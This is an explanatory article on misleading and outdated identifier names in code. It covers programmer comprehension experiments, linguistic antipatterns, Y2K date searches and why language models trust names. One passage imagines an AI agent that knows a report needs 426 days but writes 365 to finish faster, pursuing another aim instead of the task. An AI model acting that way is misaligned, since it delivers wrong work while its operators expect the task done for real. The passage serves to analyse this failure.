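# Misleading names and outdated meanings in software, and how AI agents misread them

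## What names do in software and how their meaning goes wrong

An identifier is a name given to something in code or data, such as a variable (a place that holds a value), a function (a piece of code that other code can run by name), a file, a database table or a column in a table. Programmers make up most identifiers themselves. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that identifiers account for about a third of the tokens (single words or symbols of code) in large open-source projects, and about two thirds of the characters. Sometimes these names are the only documentation a program has.

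A misleading name is an identifier that suggests a meaning the thing it names does not have. Some misleading names were never accurate, while others became inaccurate when programmers changed the system but kept the old names. Both kinds mislead the people who maintain software, and they can also mislead the language models that now read and edit it.

The computer doesn't catch misleading names, because the wording of a name has no effect on how a program runs. The computer only has to match each use of a name with the place where the programmer defined it. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels: the algorithm, which the computer executes, and the natural language in identifiers and comments (notes that the computer skips), which is meant for people. A valid program has exactly one interpretation for the computer,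 but human readers guess the likeliest meaning from cues in the text because working through every statement is tiring. The paper gives the example of a function named quicksort. A programmer who knows the sorting method of that name can read the name and skip the code, which is fine as long as the name is correct.

A three-line function makes the point concrete:

```
def add_tax(price, rate):
    tax = price * rate
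    return price + tax
```

Given a price of 100 and a rate of 0.2, it returns 120. Here is the same function with its names removed:

```
def f(a, b):
    c = a * b
    return a + c
```

And here it is with names that point the wrong way:

```
def apply_discount(price, rate):
    saving = price * rate
    return price + saving
```

All three return 120. Behaviour-preserving renaming means changing identifiers consistently, so that the program runs exactly as before. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a testing framework on such renaming, leave out cases where a name affects how a running program finds something or interacts with the outside world. For example, if another company's software reads a database column by name, renaming the column breaks that software.

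Anyone who reads only the top line of the last version will expect 80, the price after a discount. This is a directional effect, an error towards the meaning that the wrong name suggests. A reader who tries to work out f(a, b) and gets 130 is also wrong, but the names did not suggest that answer.

### How a name fails

An uninformative name, such as var1 or WS-FLD-7 in an old business program, conveys nothing about meaning. These names are a nuisance, but the reader at least knows that something is missing and has to look elsewhere.

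A name can also be wrong from the beginning, even without much carelessness. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, gives the example of a list of numbers called `str`. Most programmers read `str` as "string", meaning a piece of text, but whoever wrote the code had shortened "start". People also differ in the names they choose. When Feitelson and colleagues asked students and professional developers to name things in set scenarios, the median probability that two of them would pick the same name was 6.9%, though most people usually understood a name once somebody had chosen it. Researchers have catalogued recurring mismatches between a name or comment and the code as linguistic antipatterns. One is a "set" method that returns a value, when by convention it should only store one. Feitelson also cites an experiment in which misleading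 names did more harm than single-letter names.

Names can also become outdated when code changes. Suppose a programmer names a constant TIMEOUT_30 because it sets a wait of thirty seconds, and a colleague later raises the value to 90 without changing the name. The code still works, and keeping the name can even be the cautious choice, since other code may depend on it. This is a small case of legacy semantics, a meaning that a system's history has fixed and that its present name or wording does not reveal.

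Finally, one name or value can have two meanings in two places. *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) describes a small program for personnel records with a variable IREC. According to the documentation, IREC held the position of the current record, or 0 if no such record existed. To save time, the search routine reused the record from the previous command if the user asked for the same person again. The delete routine set IREC to 0 to stop the search routine from returning a deleted record. One experienced programmer missed this and thought the 0 just meant that the record was gone. As a result, his modified program searched the database unnecessarily whenever a user restored a record just after deleting it.

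### An annual report covering 426 days

The Daily WTF, a website that collects programmers' stories of bad code, has an example worth following in full. A programmer, Michael, was converting old reports into a more modern system. The originals were in Intelligent Query, a reporting language on mainframe computers. Nobody had a precise description of what the reports should do, so the project relied on a parity test, which means running the old and the new program on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. For one report the outputs differed. Its title contained the word "Annual", one of its key variables was TODAYS-365, and Michael had checked that the new version fetched exactly one year of data. Then, among many hundreds of lines, he found this one:

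```
SUBTRACT TODAYS-DATE MINUS 426 GIVING TODAYS-365.
```

The line subtracts 426 days from today's date and stores the result in TODAYS-365, so the report covers a year and about two months. On 31 December 2025, it would reach back to 31 October 2024, but a reader of the title would expect it to reach back only to 31 December 2024.

Suppose somebody now asks for a new program to "run the annual report". A reader who trusts the names will write 365, which loses 61 days of records, and can point to both the title and the variable name to justify it. Using 426, as the existing arithmetic does, reproduces the old output. A reader who first asks why the number is 426 could end up with either figure, depending on the answer.

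The Daily WTF guesses that the report originally covered a year, that the requirement then changed, perhaps because of fiscal years, and that changing one number was the least invasive way to meet it. If that is right, 426 is correct and only the names are wrong. But the code alone can't rule out that somebody widened the window for one late audit and forgot to change it back, or mistyped the number. In those cases, the people who receive the report might want 365 days.

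So the meaning of the request depends on more than the program. A specification, in the broad sense, is everything that tells a reader what a system should do, including instructions, documentation and the names these refer to. The specification for Michael's project clearly required the new system to behave exactly as the old one did, so writing 365 is a specification misreading, which means acting on a meaning that the words suggest but that the specification, correctly understood, does not have. If an accountant had asked for the figures for the past twelve months, writing 426 would have been the mistake, even though it matched the original.

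The parity test caught Michael's error because it compares how the old and new programs behave and ignores names. It would not have helped with the accountant's problem, since the old program was wrong for that purpose too. It could also have missed Michael's error if the test data had contained no records from the extra two months.

Code shows what a program does, but often not what its author was trying to achieve, and Letovsky and Soloway see recovering those intentions as the goal of understanding a program. They distinguish a variable's role (which information it holds) from its goal (why the program keeps that information). In the personnel program, NCHNGE counted the changes to the database during a session. The name was fair and the documentation was accurate, but a programmer adding a command to restore deleted records could not infer the variable's purpose from its name. He wondered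 aloud whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and had the command add one to the count. But the program used the count only to decide, at the end of the session, whether the database needed saving. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the command should have subtracted one. His version saves the database more often than necessary.

### Guessing first and checking afterwards

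Programmers could not get much done if they ignored names and just read the code. Names play a large part in the main psychological account of how people read programs, which Ruven Brooks sketched in 1978 and developed in 1983. On this account, a programmer works from the top down, forming hypotheses about what a program does and then testing them.

*Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes the steps a reader takes to understand a program. The reader forms a primary hypothesis about the whole program, such as "this program produces invoices", on learning anything about its purpose. Hearing the program's name is usually enough. The reader then forms narrower hypotheses until one is specific enough to compare with visible details of the code. Brooks calls such a detail a beacon, a familiar feature from which a reader guesses what the whole does. A typical beacon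 for sorting is a pair of loops (instructions that repeat) containing a comparison and a swap of two values. The reader scans for beacons and marks off the lines that a hypothesis explains, until no lines or hypotheses are left over.

Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether beacons matter by having programmers study a program briefly and then recall it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% and 30%, respectively. Tiemens warns against reading much into the novices' result, because the other lines included easy markers such as "begin" and "end", and many of the beacon lines were deep inside the program. The safer conclusion is that experienced readers notice beacons. Programmers also intuitively expect a function's name to match its content, an observation that Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, traces to Soloway and Ehrlich.

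When the guess is wrong, readers tend to keep reinterpreting the code to fit it, Tiemens notes, because people can rarely come up with many alternative explanations for the same behaviour. If a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader will go on believing that it sorts them even after finding no code that looks like sorting. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, a 2022 literature review, likewise describes how programmers form expectations from prior knowledge and then look for features that confirm them.

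Michael's report fits this rather well. The word "Annual" suggests the hypothesis, and TODAYS-365 seems to confirm it. But if both names date from the same original requirement, as The Daily WTF's guess implies, they went out of date together and are hardly independent evidence, so the variable adds much less support than it seems to. The subtraction is the only evidence of a different kind.

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) lists the usual ways programmers check a hypothesis about code: simulating the program mentally line by line, running it on targeted test cases, or searching for beacons that contradict the hypothesis. Programmers can also work from the bottom up, combining small groups of statements into larger units until the whole makes sense. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that developers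 switch between the two directions. Wyrich cites work by Koenemann and Robertson which found that programmers work bottom-up only when they have no hypothesis, when one has failed, or when the code bears directly on the task. An uninformative name gives the reader no hypothesis, so they turn to the code, but a plausible wrong name supplies one, and the reader may then see no need to look at the code.

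### Why a language model learns to trust names

Names are worth trusting because people write code in regular ways, and language models learn from that regularity. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012), the classic paper on this idea, argued that programming languages allow endless variety, but the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, and therefore predictable. For example, anyone who has programmed in a language like Java and sees `for(i=0;i<10` knows that `;i++){` probably comes next.

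They tested this with n-gram models, which predict a token from the few tokens before it. With three tokens of context, the estimate is a ratio of counts:

p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃ followed by anything)

The measure of success was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | the tokens before aᵢ)

A value of H bits is about as uncertain as a choice among 2ᴴ equally likely options. English text had a little under 8 bits at best, or somewhat fewer than 256 options. Some of the Java projects had less than 2 bits, or fewer than four options. Today's language models are vastly larger and use far more context, but their basic training is still to predict what comes next.

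Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that this regularity arises because programmers know somebody will have to read their code, and so tend to pair a conventional name with a conventional way of writing the code for a given purpose. The name therefore carries information about the code. Suppose that 99 out of 100 functions named compute_max return the largest of some numbers. A model that relies on the name alone is right 99 times in 100, and reading the body as well would gain it only one more case. This toy calculation shows why training on mostly well-named code gives a model little reason to put the body first when the name and body conflict.

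*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function named compute_max that adds numbers up. A model that says this function returns the maximum is misgeneralizing, because it applies a rule from ordinary cases, that names describe behaviour, to a case where the rule fails. This error tends to come from shortcut learning, in which a model learns during training to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in ordinary data but isn't what makes the answer right. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, researchers have used specially built counterexamples to separate models that grasp the relation from models that rely on superficial cues in the wording. Renaming code without changing its behaviour tests for the same problem, and both Le and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found that models generally did worse after such renaming.

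Shen and colleagues call a model's reliance on names expected and often beneficial. They treat the problem as one of calibration, asking whether that reliance remains appropriate when names are missing or conflict with the code. Local naming habits may add a further difficulty. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project, it predicted code in other projects less well than code in its own, because each project has its own vocabulary. A general sense of what names mean, learned from thousands of projects, could therefore be a poor guide to the code of a company that has long used "annual" to mean fourteen months.

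### Misreading a task and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. Suppose an agent converts Michael's report and writes 365. Perhaps it was trying to do what the project needed and assumed the variable's name was accurate. Or perhaps it found the 426, understood that the project needed the old behaviour, and wrote 365 anyway because it gave more weight to some other aim, such as finishing sooner. The resulting program is the same, but an agent that misreads the name is wrong about what the task requires, while an agent with the wrong goal may know what it requires.

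A misreading and a different aim should need different fixes. Pointing out the 426 ought to be enough to correct a misreading, and renaming the variable to REPORT-START-DATE might have prevented it, but neither would do much about an agent with another aim. The terms are confusing because AI safety researchers also speak of goal misgeneralization, where a system learns an aim that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Misgeneralization about names concerns a belief. An agent can have both problems. If training has rewarded it for speed, it may sincerely misread TODAYS-365 and also have a general habit of not checking.

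## Programmers reading code with good, bad and missing names

Researchers can test whether a plausible wrong name does more harm than no name by giving people the same code with different names. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, did this with nine professional developers and six methods (Java's word for functions). The developers had 3 to 20 years of experience and worked in one division of a large technology company in Israel. All were men, because an earlier study had suggested that men might cope better than women with single-letter names. The methods came from widely used collections of ready-made Java code and did general work with text and lists, so understanding them took no specialist knowledge.

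For each method, some developers saw the original variable names, while others started with every variable renamed a, b, c and so on. Each developer read some methods each way. Those who started with letters explained what they thought the method did. The experimenter then revealed the real names in two batches, one for the parameters (the values a method receives from the code that runs it) and one for the local variables (which exist only inside the method). Each stage lasted up to ten minutes. The researchers replaced the method's own name with xxx for everyone.

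Each developer was timed until they gave a correct explanation. Those who started with letters in place of names had often seen some real names by then, so their times don't measure how long it takes to read code without names. Avidan and Feitelson think reading without any names would probably have taken longer.

| Method | What it does | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse | Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
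| indexOfAny | Finds the first place where any of several pieces of text occurs | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| substringsBetween | Collects the text between opening and closing markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| replaceChars | Swaps individual characters for others | 4.5–10 minutes, but two of four answers wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| repeat | Repeats a piece of text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
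| abbreviateMiddle | Shortens a text by cutting out its middle | One wrong answer, and one developer gave up after 21 minutes | About the same time, all correct |

The original names clearly helped with the first three methods. Avidan and Feitelson used the Mann-Whitney U test, which suits small samples because it depends only on the order of the times. The test compares every developer who had the names with every developer who started with letters instead, and U is the number of pairs in which the developer with the names was slower. U was 0 for indexOfAny and 1 for reverse. Results that lopsided would turn up less than 5% of the time if the names made no difference.

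Parameter names seemed to matter most. Developers rated them as more useful than the names of local variables in 79% of cases. In the method `reverse`, all six developers who first saw letters in place of names understood the method only after seeing the parameter names. One parameter was called `endIndexExclusive`, which means that the reversal stops just before that position. The code subtracts 1 for this reason, but all six overlooked the exclusive end until they saw the name. One said he had noticed the −1 from the start but hadn't treated it properly. Parameters had some advantages, though. They come at the top of a method, and the experimenter asked what the method did, which has more to do with its inputs and outputs than with the steps in between.

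### A method that half its readers got wrong

Avidan (2016), in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, the thesis behind the experiment, gives the full code of replaceChars. Shortened and translated into the language Python, it looks like this:

```
def xxx(str, searchChars, replaceChars):
    result = ""
    for ch in str:
        index = searchChars.find(ch)
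        if index == -1:
            result += ch
        elif index < len(replaceChars):
            result += replaceChars[index]
    return result
```

The method looks for each character of `str` in `searchChars`. If the character isn't there, `find` returns −1 and the method keeps the character. Otherwise, the method replaces it with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`, or drops it if `replaceChars` is too short.

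Suppose the inputs are "hello", "el" and "ip". The e becomes i and both l's become p, so the result is "hippo". An ordinary text replacement would replace "el" as a unit with "ip" and return "hiplo".

Three of the four developers who had the original names decided within a few minutes that this was an ordinary text replacement. They thought the parameters made that fairly clear and that they only needed to confirm it. One changed his mind after reading further, but the other two kept their first answer. Both made the mistake the names suggested, so the names led them toward a particular error. Every developer who started with letters in place of names got the method right.

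The names are technically accurate, since searchChars does contain characters to search for. But searchChars is a String, Java's type for text, and a String with that name looks very much like a text to search for. Avidan and Feitelson add that "chars" and "string" can seem like synonyms to people who aren't native English speakers. Some participants suggested making the parameters lists of characters, which would fix the problem without changing either name.

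The method abbreviateMiddle has a more obviously bad variable name, targetSting (a misspelling of "target string" in the published code). Given the text "abcdefghij", the marker ".." and a length of 6, the method returns "ab..ij". The name targetSting suggests a piece of text, but the variable holds the number of original characters to keep, which is 4 here. Avidan and Feitelson suggest calling it lengthToCopy. Participants also wanted to know what the parameter length was the length of. The names may not explain all of the difficulty, because participants also struggled to see why anybody would want such a method.

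Avidan and Feitelson count `repeat` as the third method with poor names, because participants found some of them confusing. For example, `len` and `size` mean practically the same thing, but one is the length of the original text and the other the length of the result. The real names also gave no significant advantage in time. Avidan attributes this to the other group recognizing a familiar pattern in the code, where the length of the result is the original length times the number of repeats. But the test could hardly have found a significant difference, because only three people remained in each group after the researchers discarded one session. The developers with real names were mostly faster, but even if all three had beaten all three without, a split that clean, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in ten.

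### What nine developers can establish

The experiment shows that ordinary names in respected, heavily used code can lead experienced programmers to a confident wrong answer, since a handful of cases is enough to show that this can happen. Avidan and Feitelson also conclude that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker. If four developers read each version of replaceChars and two of the eight answered wrongly, chance alone would put both in the group with names about 21% of the time. A similar pattern in abbreviateMiddle adds some support, but the researchers noticed both patterns only after seeing the results.

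The way the experimenter revealed the names is a bigger problem. With replaceChars, the developers who started from letters needed only the first batch of real names to reach the answer, whichever batch it was, so they succeeded with some of the troublesome names in front of them. Unlike the other developers, they had already spent several minutes with the code. The result may therefore mean that reading the code first protects people from a misleading name, rather than that letters are better.

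We also can't use the experiment to estimate how common bad names are, even though half of the six methods had them. Avidan and Feitelson chose the methods by hand after looking through more than 200 classes (units of Java code) and left out methods whose purpose was easy to guess, which probably removed many of the best-named ones.

### From adequate names to descriptive ones

Most working code has neither single-letter names nor plainly misleading ones, so it also helps to know how much a descriptive name improves on an adequate one. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short names such as `input` with longer ones such as `notConverted`. The study analysed results from 88 Java developers, who each looked for one fault in each of four short programs. Two of the faults were semantic defects, where the code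 runs but does the wrong thing, and two were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which make the code invalid.

One program should have turned `names_like_this` into `namesLikeThis`, but it made the first letter of each added word lower case instead of upper case. In the version with long names, the faulty line uses `lowercaseFirstLetter` inside a method called `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase`. A reader who knows that "camel case" means capitals in the middle can spot the mismatch from the names alone. The mismatch is less obvious with the short names, `lowercase` and `camelcase`.

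Developers found the semantic defects about 14% faster, or roughly 30 seconds sooner, with descriptive names. They also scrolled back and forth less. The advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax errors, which makes sense, because a programmer can spot a missing bracket without knowing what the program is for.

The advantage of descriptive names also nearly disappeared among less experienced programmers. Programmers with seven or more years of experience took 160 seconds on average with descriptive names and 208 with short ones. Those with six years or fewer took 226 and 238 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Schankin and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't show that the two groups differ. They suggest, as one explanation, that experienced programmers have more knowledge for a descriptive name to bring to mind. If so, a wrong name may also hinder them more,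 but the study didn't test this because all its names were meant to be accurate.

The effect was small, with naming style explaining about 2% of the variation in times, and the main result was only just significant (p = 0.048). The median participant was 23 years old. The researchers excluded anyone who took more than ten minutes or three attempts to find a fault, so the study provides little evidence about readers who got badly stuck.

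Other studies have reached different conclusions. Schankin and colleagues cite a study by Aman and colleagues in which Java methods needed more bug fixes when their local variables had multi-word names. Avidan and Feitelson suspect that some of the disagreement in this field comes from unnoticed bad names in the test material.

### A catalogue of mismatches

For *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) searched for bad names deliberately, whereas Avidan and Feitelson found theirs by accident. They read code from three open-source Java projects and checked whether the name of each method or attribute (a variable that stores part of an object's data) agreed with its comment, its type and the code itself. They identified 17 linguistic antipatterns in six classes.

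| Class | Example | The mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A method does more than its name says | `int isValid()` | The name suggests yes or no, but the method returns a number with three possible values |
| A method does less than its name says | `void getMethodBodies(...)` | "Get" suggests that the method returns something, but it returns nothing |
| A method does the opposite | `isNavigateForwardEnabled()` | The comment describes navigating back |
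| An attribute holds more than its name says | `Vector target` | The name is singular, but the attribute holds a collection |
| An attribute holds less than its name says | `boolean stats` | The name is plural, but the attribute holds a single true or false |
| An attribute holds the opposite | `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` | The comment describes a pattern for things to exclude |

They then ran an automatic detector on ten open-source projects in Java and C++. It flagged 3,909 cases among about 130,000 methods and 6,163 among about 82,000 attributes, or roughly 3% and 7.5% if it flagged no method or attribute more than once. The most common case was an attribute that has a singular name but holds several things.

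Violations look more common if we count only the names that could break a given rule. About 70% of attributes with plural names held a single item, and 69% of methods with names like "check" or "validate" had neither a return value nor an explanation of how to get the result. Programmers break these conventions so often that readers may not expect a "check" method to return anything, in which case the name misleads few people.

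Arnaoudova and colleagues also asked 30 developers, most of them graduate students, to judge 17 examples with an antipattern and 8 without. None had worked on the code or knew what the study was about, though each question pointed to the feature at issue. Overall, 69% considered the antipatterns poor or very poor practice. They objected most to plain contradictions and much less to methods that did something extra. Only 36% objected to a "get" method that did more than fetch a value.

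In a second survey, 14 developers judged examples from projects they worked on and rated the practice as poor 51% of the time. Arnaoudova and colleagues think that people who know a program get used to some of its odd names. The developers' most common explanation for the mismatches, given eight times, was that the code had changed after somebody named it. Seven times they called the mismatch a deliberate choice or a matter of taste, and five times they said nobody had thought hard enough about the name. They later removed 5 of the 47 examples.

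### Measuring the effort

Developers may dislike a name that doesn't make their work any harder, so the next step is to measure how names affect difficulty. For *The Effect of Poor Source Code Lexicon and Readability*, Fakhoury, Ma and Arnaoudova (2018) had 15 students read code while wearing a headband that shines near-infrared light into the forehead. The returning light indicates the blood oxygen level at the front of the brain, which tends to rise as a task gets harder. An eye tracker recorded where each student was looking. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to 25 students.

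Each student looked for a planted bug in three short pieces of code. The researchers had prepared four versions of each piece: clean, with linguistic antipatterns, with poor layout and structure, and with both problems. To add linguistic antipatterns, for example, they renamed a method from firstIndexOfAny to setFirstIndexOfAny and changed its comment to describe the last match instead of the first.

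| Version | Students who found the bug | Mental effort compared with the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 of 17 | |
| Antipatterns | 10 of 15 | Higher (p = 0.005) |
| Poor structure | 11 of 19 | No significant difference (p = 0.246) |
| Both | 7 of 17 | No significant difference (p = 0.624) |

Students put more effort into reading code with antipatterns. Their effort was highest when they looked at the affected names, but it also rose on the ordinary names around them. Six students spent time searching for a condition that a comment described but the code didn't contain. Another realized only afterwards that a plural name had made them think of a single value as several.

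The missing effect in the last row is puzzling, because that version also had antipatterns and the fewest students found its bug. Four students showed less effort on it than on clean code, and all four missed the bug. Fakhoury and colleagues report that the names and layout had misled them. Perhaps a reader who accepts a wrong meaning doesn't need to work hard. If so, brain imaging is better at detecting readers who notice a wrong meaning than readers who accept it.

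There are reasons to be careful with the positive result as well. The researchers rescaled each reading between the lowest and highest values recorded for that piece of code:

scaled value = (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This makes people comparable, but a high average then means that a student spent much of the task near their own peak, which could be low. The reported effect size is 0.992 on a scale that ends at 1, which would mean the two groups hardly overlapped. Groups of this size with so little overlap should give a p-value far below 0.005, so at least one of the figures looks wrong. The altered code also combined bad names with false comments, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra effort came from the names.

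### Looking for the bugs

If antipatterns confuse people, they should also cause bugs. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs* (Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, 2018) looked for such bugs in real projects. An application programming interface (API) is the set of methods that a library of reusable code offers to other programs. Programmers often know a library's methods only by their names and documentation, so misleading names might be especially harmful in APIs.

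The researchers took 75 Java libraries and 14,743 projects that used them, and found the change in which each project first used each library method. They then worked backwards from later bug fixes to the changes that had last touched the repaired lines, and treated those as the changes that had introduced the bugs. Of the 2,734 changes that brought in a method with an antipattern, 122 introduced a bug. The figure for other methods was 1,980 out of 56,898. The comparison is an odds ratio:

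(122 / 2,612) / (1,980 / 54,918) ≈ 1.29

So the odds of a bug were 29% higher with an antipattern. In simple percentages, this is 4.5% of changes against 3.5%.

The difference was statistically significant, and three antipatterns seemed to account for most of it. But when the researchers read the changes behind those three, they found no bug that they could attribute to a misleading name or comment. For example, one flagged method, isTrue, returns nothing although its name sounds like a question. Its purpose is clear enough in context, because it belongs to a class called Assert, whose methods stop the program with an error if a condition is false. Another, toJson, converts data to a standard text format and returns nothing, but its documentation explains that it writes the text to a destination the programmer supplies.

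Aghajani and colleagues could not explain the statistical difference. Perhaps programmers tend to use these methods in code that is more error-prone for other reasons. Java's type checking may also hide some of the harm. If a programmer expects isValid to return yes or no but it returns a number, the compiler rejects the number as a condition, and the programmer finds out before the program runs. Many of the antipatterns involve this sort of mismatch. The compiler would not warn about a variable called TODAYS-365 that reaches back 426 days, because both figures are numbers.

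The researchers also checked Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. Methods with antipatterns were about twice as likely to appear in a question, but the number of questions per method did not differ significantly. The researchers read all 135 questions that mentioned an affected method and found only three where the antipattern might have caused the confusion. Many of the others used the method but asked about something else.

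The study suggests that these particular mismatches are not a major source of bugs in Java projects. Misleading names could still cause harm that the data would not show, such as a bug that nobody found, or a misunderstanding that wasted an hour of a programmer's time without affecting the finished code.

### Detecting mismatches automatically

Arnaoudova et al. and Aghajani et al. both used a detector called LAPD. It splits a name into words, works out their grammatical roles and looks up opposites such as "include" and "exclude" in a dictionary database. It then applies a rule for each antipattern. For instance, if a method's name starts with "get", the tool looks for an attribute with the matching name and checks whether the method does anything besides return it.

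Arnaoudova and colleagues put the tool's average precision at 72%, so about 28 in every 100 warnings are false alarms. Aghajani and colleagues report a precision of about 77% for the antipatterns that concern methods. Even a correct warning can be useless, as isTrue shows. The tool can also miss checks made in another method. It flagged a method called concat because the documentation promised an error for missing data and the method contained no such check, but concat passed the data to a second method that did the checking.

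Precision describes only the warnings a tool gives, so it doesn't account for the bad names the tool overlooks. The catalogue covers methods and attributes, so it has no rule for a parameter like searchChars or a local variable like targetSting. It also has no rule for a compute_max method that adds up its numbers, because the method returns a number, as its name suggests. To catch that, a tool would have to work out what the code does and compare it with what people usually mean by the name.

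Avidan and Feitelson recommend that programmers who review each other's code check that they interpret the names the same way. This takes little effort and would probably catch a parameter called `length`. It might not have caught `searchChars`, because the two developers who got `replaceChars` wrong would have agreed with each other.

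## Searching for dates by name before the year 2000

Detectors like LAPD look for names that don't fit the code. In the late 1990s, programmers had to use names to find code that handled dates, in enormous amounts of software and without knowing which names they could trust. Older programs typically stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed the "19", so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. This was the two-digit-year problem, or Y2K. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give somebody born in 1960 an age of 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Some systems had problems years earlier, because bonds and life insurance policies involve dates far in the future. Smith, Müller and Tilley (1997), in *The Year 2000 Problem*, cite an estimate of $300–600 billion for repairs worldwide. They add that one application could contain 40 to 50 date formats, and that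 often as much as 10% of the code needed changing.

Programmers could widen the years to four digits, or keep two digits and infer the century from a cut-off year (windowing). Either way, they first had to find the dates. Much of the code was in COBOL, a business language with no special type for dates, and some was in RPG, a language common on IBM's mid-range business computers. A COBOL programmer declares a date in the same way as a sum of money:

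```
05 JOIN-DATE  PIC 9(6).
05 PENALTY    PIC 9(6).
```

PIC 9(6) means six digits. Apart from the names, nothing in these two lines suggests which field holds a date.

### Making a list of patterns

The search usually started from a list of name patterns, such as `*-DATE` and `*-YY`, where the asterisk stands for any characters. A tool scanned the code for matching names, and a programmer reviewed the candidates. Too many patterns produced false hits (fields that matched but held no date), while a forgotten pattern meant missed dates. In *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, Gothard and Rodner (1998) call making this list the most important step in the analysis and conversion, and they advise trying it on sample code and adjusting it. Both worked for a company that sold year-2000 tools.

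No standard list of search words would suit everybody. Van Deursen, Klint and Sellink (1997), in *Validating Year 2000 Compliance*, point out that the right words depend on the program and on the language its programmers spoke. A Dutch programmer might have called a year JAAR. They suggest giving each word a level of confidence, since YEAR is more likely to indicate a date than BEGIN, and listing known exceptions. For example, CURR in a program about money probably means "currency", not "current date". Smith and colleagues likewise recommend that each organisation build up its own library of naming conventions and exclusions over repeated searches.

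Excluding names can also cause a search to miss dates. The manual for SmartFind, a search tool from Micro Focus, explains how to search for `*DATE*` and then filter out `*UPDATE`. Read literally, the filter removes names that end in UPDATE, so it would remove LAST-UPDATE, which may well hold a date, and keep UPDATE-COUNT, which probably doesn't. According to the manual, users can partly guard against this by giving a field's full name, which keeps the field on the list whatever the filters.

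RPG programmers could often search more than names. MC Press Online's *Chasing Names to Find Your Dates* offered a free tool to small firms that had left the problem until the last moment. According to the article, a friend at IBM called this kind of tool a "name catcher". The tool searched the names, descriptions, column headings and sizes of database fields, and saved every match in a list of possible dates.

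A field's column heading or description can correct a bad guess from its name. The tool's own results file has fields called DTFILE and DTLIB, and a search for names starting with DT, a common abbreviation for "date", would flag both. Their column headings, "FILE NAME" and "LIBRARY NAME", show that neither field holds a date. But programmers didn't always write headings or descriptions, and the tool could only search files whose layout the system had on record.

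### A worked example

Here is a constructed example, a membership program with twelve fields, six of which hold dates or years.

| Field | Format | What it holds | Date or year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOIN-DATE | 6 digits | Date of joining | Yes |
| BIRTH-DATE | 6 digits | Date of birth | Yes |
| DATE-PAID | 6 digits | Date of last payment | Yes |
| RENEWAL-YY | 2 digits | Year of renewal | Yes |
| EXPIRY | 6 digits | Date membership ends | Yes |
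| WS-FLD-7 | 2 digits | Year printed on the next card | Yes |
| UPDATE-COUNT | 4 digits | Number of changes to the record | No |
| MANDATE-NO | 10 digits | Number of the bank payment mandate | No |
| PENALTY | 6 digits | Charge for late payment | No |
| CATEGORY | 2 digits | Type of membership | No |
| COUNTRY | 3 letters | Country code | No |
| MEMBER-NAME | 30 letters | Name | No |

Two fractions describe how well a search does:

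share of hits that are right = dates flagged / all fields flagged

share of dates found = dates flagged / all dates in the program

The first is precision, as in the figures for LAPD, and the second is usually called recall. Three lists of patterns give these results:

| Patterns | Fields flagged | Dates among them | Hits that are right | Dates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*-DATE`, `*-YY` | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
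| `*DATE*`, `*-YY` | 6 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| `*DATE*`, `*Y` | 10 | 5 | 50% | 83% |

The narrow list produces no false hits but misses half the dates. Searching for DATE anywhere in a name also finds DATE-PAID, but it falsely matches UPDATE-COUNT and MANDATE-NO. Accepting every name that ends in Y finds EXPIRY but adds three more false hits. None of the lists finds the date in WS-FLD-7, because nothing in that name suggests one.

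The false hits would be a much bigger problem in real code, where most fields have nothing to do with dates. A reviewer can easily discard five wrong candidates, but not fifty thousand. Flagging every field would avoid misses, but the reviewer would still have to check every field. *Program plan recognition for year 2000 tools* (van Deursen, Quilici and Woods, 2000) therefore identifies false hits as the main challenge for these tools. Gothard and Rodner aim for few false hits and no misses, which makes sense because a reviewer can discard a false hit but never sees a field that the search missed.

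It is hard to measure how often real searches made each error. *Validating Year 2000 Compliance* explains that working out a tool's error rate requires knowing which fields really hold dates, which is what the tool was used to find out. It suggests estimating the rate by comparing several tools, having people inspect some of the code, or running the programs with the clock set forward to 2000. However, tools that rely on similar patterns will all miss WS-FLD-7, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

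### Checking formats and stored data

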